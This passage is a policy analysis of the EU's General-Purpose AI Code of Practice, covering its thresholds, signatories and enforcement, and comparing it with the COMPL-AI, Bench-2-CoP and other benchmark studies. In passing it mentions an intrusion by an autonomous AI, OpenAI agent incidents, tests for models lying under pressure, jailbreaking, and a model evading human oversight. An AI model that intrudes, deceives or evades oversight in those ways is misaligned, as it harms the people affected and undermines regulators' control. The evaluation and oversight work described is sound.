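The Code specifies deadlines, sample sizes and the strength of a hypothetical hacker, but it doesn't require any particular benchmark or set a score that a model must reach or stay below. Two companies could test their models for biological risk in different ways, set different thresholds and both follow the Code, as long as each can justify its choices.

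The closest thing the Code has to a pass mark is a comparison between models. A developer can skip some of the work, including external evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. One condition is that, on suitable benchmarks chosen by the developer, the new model scores no higher than the old one for general and dangerous capabilities. Small increases are allowed if they don't materially add to the risk.

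The Code requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", a standard that rises as the field improves. A fixed exam would soon be too easy, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the Code's standard requires people at the AI Office who know the state of the art, read each company's justification and are able to reject it. The Code is a much better guide than Article 55 to whether a developer tested the right thing well enough, but the developer, and then the AI Office, must still decide how much risk is too much.

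The chairs asked for the text to be reviewed regularly, for instance every two years, and for emergency updates in rare cases. They also warned that hundreds of models could cross the compute threshold within a few years, which would make the chapter apply to many more companies than the handful they had in mind.

### Who counts as a provider, and who signed

On 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code, the Commission published guidelines on whom the duties cover. As a rule of thumb, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations (a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

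A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the recruitment firm fine-tunes a model with 400 billion parameters on a billion tokens of CVs and job advertisements. That takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations. If the original training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 1.2 × 10^25, which is 5,000 times what the fine-tuning uses. Very few firms that adapt a large model will come near that limit.

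Providers can sign the Code at any time. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier Commission list had 28. The September list omits eight of those names, none of them a well-known model developer, and includes one new one, with no explanation for the changes.

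Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that companies that haven't signed the Code could demonstrate compliance by comparing their own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. Meta, which rejected the Code, may therefore end up making this comparison. The Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, which is probably the main practical benefit of signing.

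### Working out what the Code means

Much of the Code depends on words like "appropriate" and "adequate", and the AI Office and the signatories are still working out what these require. They meet in a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, they discussed how information on real-world use could supplement pre-release tests of models, and how open companies should be about their web crawling, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The AI Office has also held a workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to serve as an external evaluator of models, and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

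On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a report on the Code's eighth commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The commitment distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. A company can satisfy the measure on these roles by following a model structure, which in a large company includes a senior executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products.

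Companies may instead divide the roles as "suitable" for their own organisation, which leaves much room for interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into priorities and a detailed checklist. A checklist makes it easier to tell whether a company has the right people in the right posts, but not whether those people make good decisions.

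### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the AI Office could only encourage providers to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission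 asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Most of these questions follow the Code closely. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received requests, and said some companies had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

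More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. They had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier informal questions. That is more companies than have signed the Code, so some of them must be non-signatories. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request and then a fine.

The requests came a few weeks after a series of security incidents at leading AI companies. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, had already complained that Europe had responded to an intrusion by an autonomous AI with "silence" (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). A Commission official told the same outlet that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. By 11 September the Commission's tone was sharper. Asked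 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Using those powers takes people who can challenge a developer's evidence, and it is doubtful that the AI Office has enough of them. In 2025 the Commission put the whole office at more than 125 staff, only some of whom supervise models. The Code's chairs wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. They also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, as at the UK's AI Security Institute. The think tank Pour Demain later called the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising GPAI models by 2030, as reported in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

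The office can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support its model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream firms, which may bring it evidence that a provider would leave out of its own report.

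## Did COMPL-AI and other academic readings shape the official guidance?

Guldimann and colleagues wanted COMPL-AI to inform the Code and called their method and results highly relevant to its drafting. The Commission clearly knew about the project, but there is no similarly clear record of the drafters using it.

### What passed between the team and the Commission

Reuters reported in *EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* that the Commission received updates throughout COMPL-AI's development and that the Commission cannot verify external tools. Sciena reported that the team also gave its results to the AI Office. In the release for the launch on 16 October 2024, the Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements". INSAIT suggested in the same release that the Code's working groups could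 use the team's reading of the Act as a starting point.

COMPL-AI came out early enough that it could have influenced the first draft of the Code, which followed four weeks later. But a spokesperson's welcome doesn't commit the AI Office to anything, and the suggestion about the working groups was only an offer.

There is no sign in the text of the Code that its drafters used COMPL-AI. In the safety and security chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the measures on evaluating and securing models cite one outside technical report, by the research organisation RAND, on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). They don't mention COMPL-AI. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists eleven chairs and vice-chairs for its safety and copyright chapters, none of whom is a COMPL-AI author. Any of COMPL-AI's twelve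 authors could still have sent in comments.

The transparency chapter has a closer link to academic work on the Act. One of the chapter's vice-chairs was Rishi Bommasani, first author of the Stanford study that graded developers in 2023. His team had found that developers published far too little, yet the Code lets them decide whether to publish the documentation form.

COMPL-AI's main contribution was a way to score models. The Code doesn't use such scores, which is stronger evidence against the paper's influence than the missing citation. Guldimann and colleagues thought that a key first step for the Code was to reduce the Act's requirements to "benchmarkable metrics and performance indicators". The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. The chairs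 had strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

### The experts the Commission recruited

The Commission had its own scientific advisers. From September 2024 to June 2025, the Joint Research Centre, working with the AI Office, ran a pool of 15 outside experts to advise on how to decide which models are general-purpose and which carry systemic risk. The experts wrote six studies, on training compute, model categories, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and model reach. They also gave input on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines during the public consultation, according to the editors' note in Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025).

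The six studies gave the experts a documented way to influence the guidelines, which COMPL-AI lacked, but the Commission did not adopt everything they proposed. One study proposed classifying a modified model as new based on changes in its behaviour. The guidelines use computing power instead, which is cruder but much easier to check. The editors stress that the studies give the experts' opinions, not the Commission's position.

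Joaquin Vanschoren's study is the closest of the six to COMPL-AI's subject. Vanschoren examines whether safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour, could help decide which models carry systemic risk. He argues that capability alone can't identify all of them, because a model less capable than the most advanced ones might still help someone carry out a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. He therefore proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that considers both a model's general capabilities and the harmful tendencies it shows in tests.

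Safety testing is expensive, so he would do it in two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a fairly cheap set of capability tests, plus checks for manipulation and loss of control.
2. Models above a capability threshold, and models meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, take more demanding tests for specific risks, including weapons and cyber offence.

The tiers partly defeat the purpose of the second trigger. A mediocre model that happened to be good at helping with nuclear weapons could fall below the threshold and pass the checks for manipulation and loss of control. It would then normally skip the weapons test unless its developer intended it for a sensitive use, even though Vanschoren wants to catch this kind of model.

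Vanschoren names three general frameworks for running safety tests. Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 types of hazard and keeps some of its prompts secret so that developers can't train for them. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness is a general testing tool on which others have built safety benchmarks. Vanschoren does not mention or cite COMPL-AI. A likely reason is that COMPL-AI's 2024 suite had no tests for the four risks he discusses, which are the ones the Code requires developers to assess.

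### The same duties, read differently

COMPL-AI and the Code start from the same law and often arrive at quite different requirements.

| Subject | COMPL-AI in 2024 | The Code in 2025 |
|--|--|--|
| Documentation | A form | A longer form, with items marked by recipient |
| Energy | A form that calculates energy use and carbon footprint | A section of the documentation form |
| Copyright | A score for not reciting books | A policy, rules for crawling and safeguards on output |
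| Cybersecurity | Resistance to prompt attacks | Protection of the model against theft |
| Bias, fairness and toxicity | 40% of the overall score | Not a compulsory risk |
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation | No tests | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
| Marking AI-generated text | A watermark test | Outside its main commitments |

COMPL-AI and the Code agree most closely on documentation and energy, but this is weak evidence of influence because both follow Annex XI of the Act. The annex requires a general description of the model, the computing resources used in training and the known or estimated energy consumption. COMPL-AI's form records the type and number of chips, their power draw and the training time, which are enough to estimate energy use. A thousand chips that each draw 700 watts for 30 days use about 504 megawatt-hours, before cooling and other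 overheads. COMPL-AI also estimates the carbon footprint, which the annex doesn't require.

The Code briefly came close to COMPL-AI on copyright. Under the March 2025 draft, signatories would have made "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model memorises protected content and repeatedly produces infringing output, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. COMPL-AI tests roughly this property, but researchers had been studying memorisation in language models for years, so the drafters could easily have got the idea elsewhere. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the final text no longer mentions memorisation. Signatories must instead use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing output. A company could arguably satisfy this with a filter that blocks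 recited passages, which would not change the model's COMPL-AI score because COMPL-AI tests the model alone.

Cybersecurity means different things in the two documents. COMPL-AI tests resistance to prompt attacks, while under the Code the same Article 55 duty means stopping people from stealing the model or gaining unauthorised access to it. The Code covers prompt attacks in a separate measure on safety mitigations, which must withstand jailbreaking (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). A developer could therefore use results like COMPL-AI's as evidence for that measure, but not as evidence that its servers are secure. The Code also covers cyber offence, which COMPL-AI's 2024 suite doesn't test.

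COMPL-AI and the Code differ most in the priority they give to bias and toxicity, which account for two of COMPL-AI's five scored principles. In the Code, discriminatory bias is one of many possible sources of risk, and the list of compulsory risks barely mentions fundamental rights, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes. This is partly because COMPL-AI combines the rules for models with those for high-risk systems, where discrimination is a central concern, while the Code covers only models. A recruitment firm that uses a model to sort CVs would learn more about its own problems from COMPL-AI's bias tests than from a report on whether the model could help build a weapon.

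Marking AI-generated text falls under Article 50(2), which has a separate official code on AI-generated content. The Code for general-purpose models mentions watermarks only as one possible aid to monitoring a model after release. Every model COMPL-AI tested in 2024 scored zero on this requirement, but its test would be useful for a model that had a watermark. The provider supplies a detector, and the test measures how often it recognises marked text, how often it wrongly flags other text, and whether the mark survives paraphrasing. Article 50(2) also requires marking to be interoperable, which the test can't establish because each provider supplies its own detector.

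### How much of the Code do public benchmarks cover?

Other benchmarks also neglected the Code's four compulsory risks, as COMPL-AI did. In their Bench-2-CoP study, Prandi and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by what each one tests. The labels were 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) from the Code, such as offensive cyber skills or a tendency to hallucinate. The team then decided which labels belong to each of the four risks and added up the questions.

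| Risk | Share of corpus | Largest component | Questions on a central capability |
|--|--|--|--|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Hallucination (104,640) | 642 on persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully (1,857) | 17 on such weapons and threats |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | 31 on offensive skills |
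| Loss of control | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | 0 on evading human oversight |

The first column overstates how well manipulation is covered, because most of that figure comes from exam questions where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. A model's knowledge of chemistry is very weak evidence of whether it could distort the beliefs of a large population. The last column is a better guide, and the questions it counts make up about 0.35% of the corpus in total. No question tested for self-replication or automated AI research.

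Using a language model to classify so many questions was reasonable, and the team checked its labels. Human experts labelled 597 questions, and Gemini's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. However, 477 of those questions came from two benchmarks. Only 30 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, where the labels look wrong.

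Gemini labelled 1,852 of the exam's questions, about three-quarters, as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is odd for an academic exam. It labelled almost exactly as many as testing hallucination and reliability, so it may have given most of the exam the same three labels. Prandi and colleagues nevertheless say the exam is the only benchmark that meaningfully tests harmful use. Without those 1,852 labels, the share for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would fall from 1.7% to 0.8%. Some totals also differ between the paper's tables.

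These errors make coverage look better than it is, so they don't weaken the main finding. The choice of benchmarks matters more, because it makes coverage look worse. The team's survey of developers lists SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation, as used by OpenAI and Anthropic, but the study leaves it out of its corpus. It also excludes confidential tests by outside evaluators. The study is therefore good evidence that six popular benchmarks can't support a risk assessment under the Code, but much weaker evidence about what developers test.

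### Company practice as a precedent

Developers' own safety policies resemble the Code's safety chapter much more than COMPL-AI does. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the 16 safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards (the reports that developers publish with their models). For most of the measures, it quotes relevant passages from at least five companies.

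This shows that many of the drafters' demands had a precedent, but not that the drafters copied them or that companies were already doing everything in the Code. Stelling and colleagues say their comparison doesn't indicate legal compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". That is compatible with the precedents, because a company may write that it values external testing without giving outsiders the access, time and model version that the Code describes.

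The comparison came out on 11 July 2025, the day after the final Code, so its published version was too late to influence the text. It may be more useful to the AI Office now, as a record of companies' stated plans before they signed.

### COMPL-AI follows the Code

The clearest documented influence is that of the Code on COMPL-AI. The team has been rebuilding its suite on Inspect, one of the three frameworks that Vanschoren names. Its aims include supporting the Code's safety and security chapter, adding a notion of risk alongside the technical requirements, and using benchmarks that are still hard for the best models, according to the project page (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*). The team warns against comparing scores from the old and new versions, even on the same benchmark, because it has changed how some of the tests work.

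In March 2026 the project page listed 27 tests, and support for the safety chapter was still one of the aims. The new tests included harder exams, real software-engineering tasks and MASK, which checks whether a model lies under pressure. None directly tested for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, cyber offence or loss of control. MASK is somewhat relevant to manipulation, but a model that lies under pressure may still be bad at persuading people. The list no longer included the 2024 tests for copyright, privacy and watermarking, so the suite had lost some of its connection to the Act while still having little connection to the Code.

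A different group has since built something closer to what the COMPL-AI team planned. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four compulsory risks and tested 18 models on 1,188 items, also using Inspect. They scored the models only on altered versions of the questions, because a model may have seen the originals in training. They reworded each question in four ways and also placed it in a simulated work setting, with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish a task.

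The score can be an average over all these versions or can count only the model's worst response to each item. The models score 14 to 37 points lower when only the worst response counts. COMPL-AI's plain averages could hide the same kind of weakness, such as when a model refuses a dangerous request four times and helps the fifth time.

The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's general capability should count against it, using the formula

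score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability, both out of 100, and w is the weight the user chooses. A model with a safety score of 75 and a capability of 60 gets 75 if capability has no weight, about 55 if w is 0.5, and 40 if only capability counts. This resembles Vanschoren's idea of considering capability and harmful behaviour together, but the user has to choose the weight, and the Code offers no guidance on it.

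Some reworded questions may no longer test the original harm. A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample still did, and the rate was lowest for manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index does not fully measure systemic risk or legal compliance, but readers may miss this. In a survey of 21 users, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent.

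LatticeFlow AI has a commercial interest in compliance testing. On its website, the company advertises a risk evaluation service for "secure, compliant business adoption" of language models, and it offers AI safety assessments with DEKRA, a testing and certification company. LatticeFlow AI's *The EU Code of Practice Explained* ends by inviting readers to contact the company about assessing their AI for risk.

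This may affect how the company presents the benchmark results, though it doesn't make them wrong. In February 2025 the company issued a press release, *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*, about smaller models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger one. The "gaps" were weaknesses in cybersecurity and bias, measured with the COMPL-AI suite. Four months earlier, the suite's creators had warned against interpreting its results in a legally binding context.
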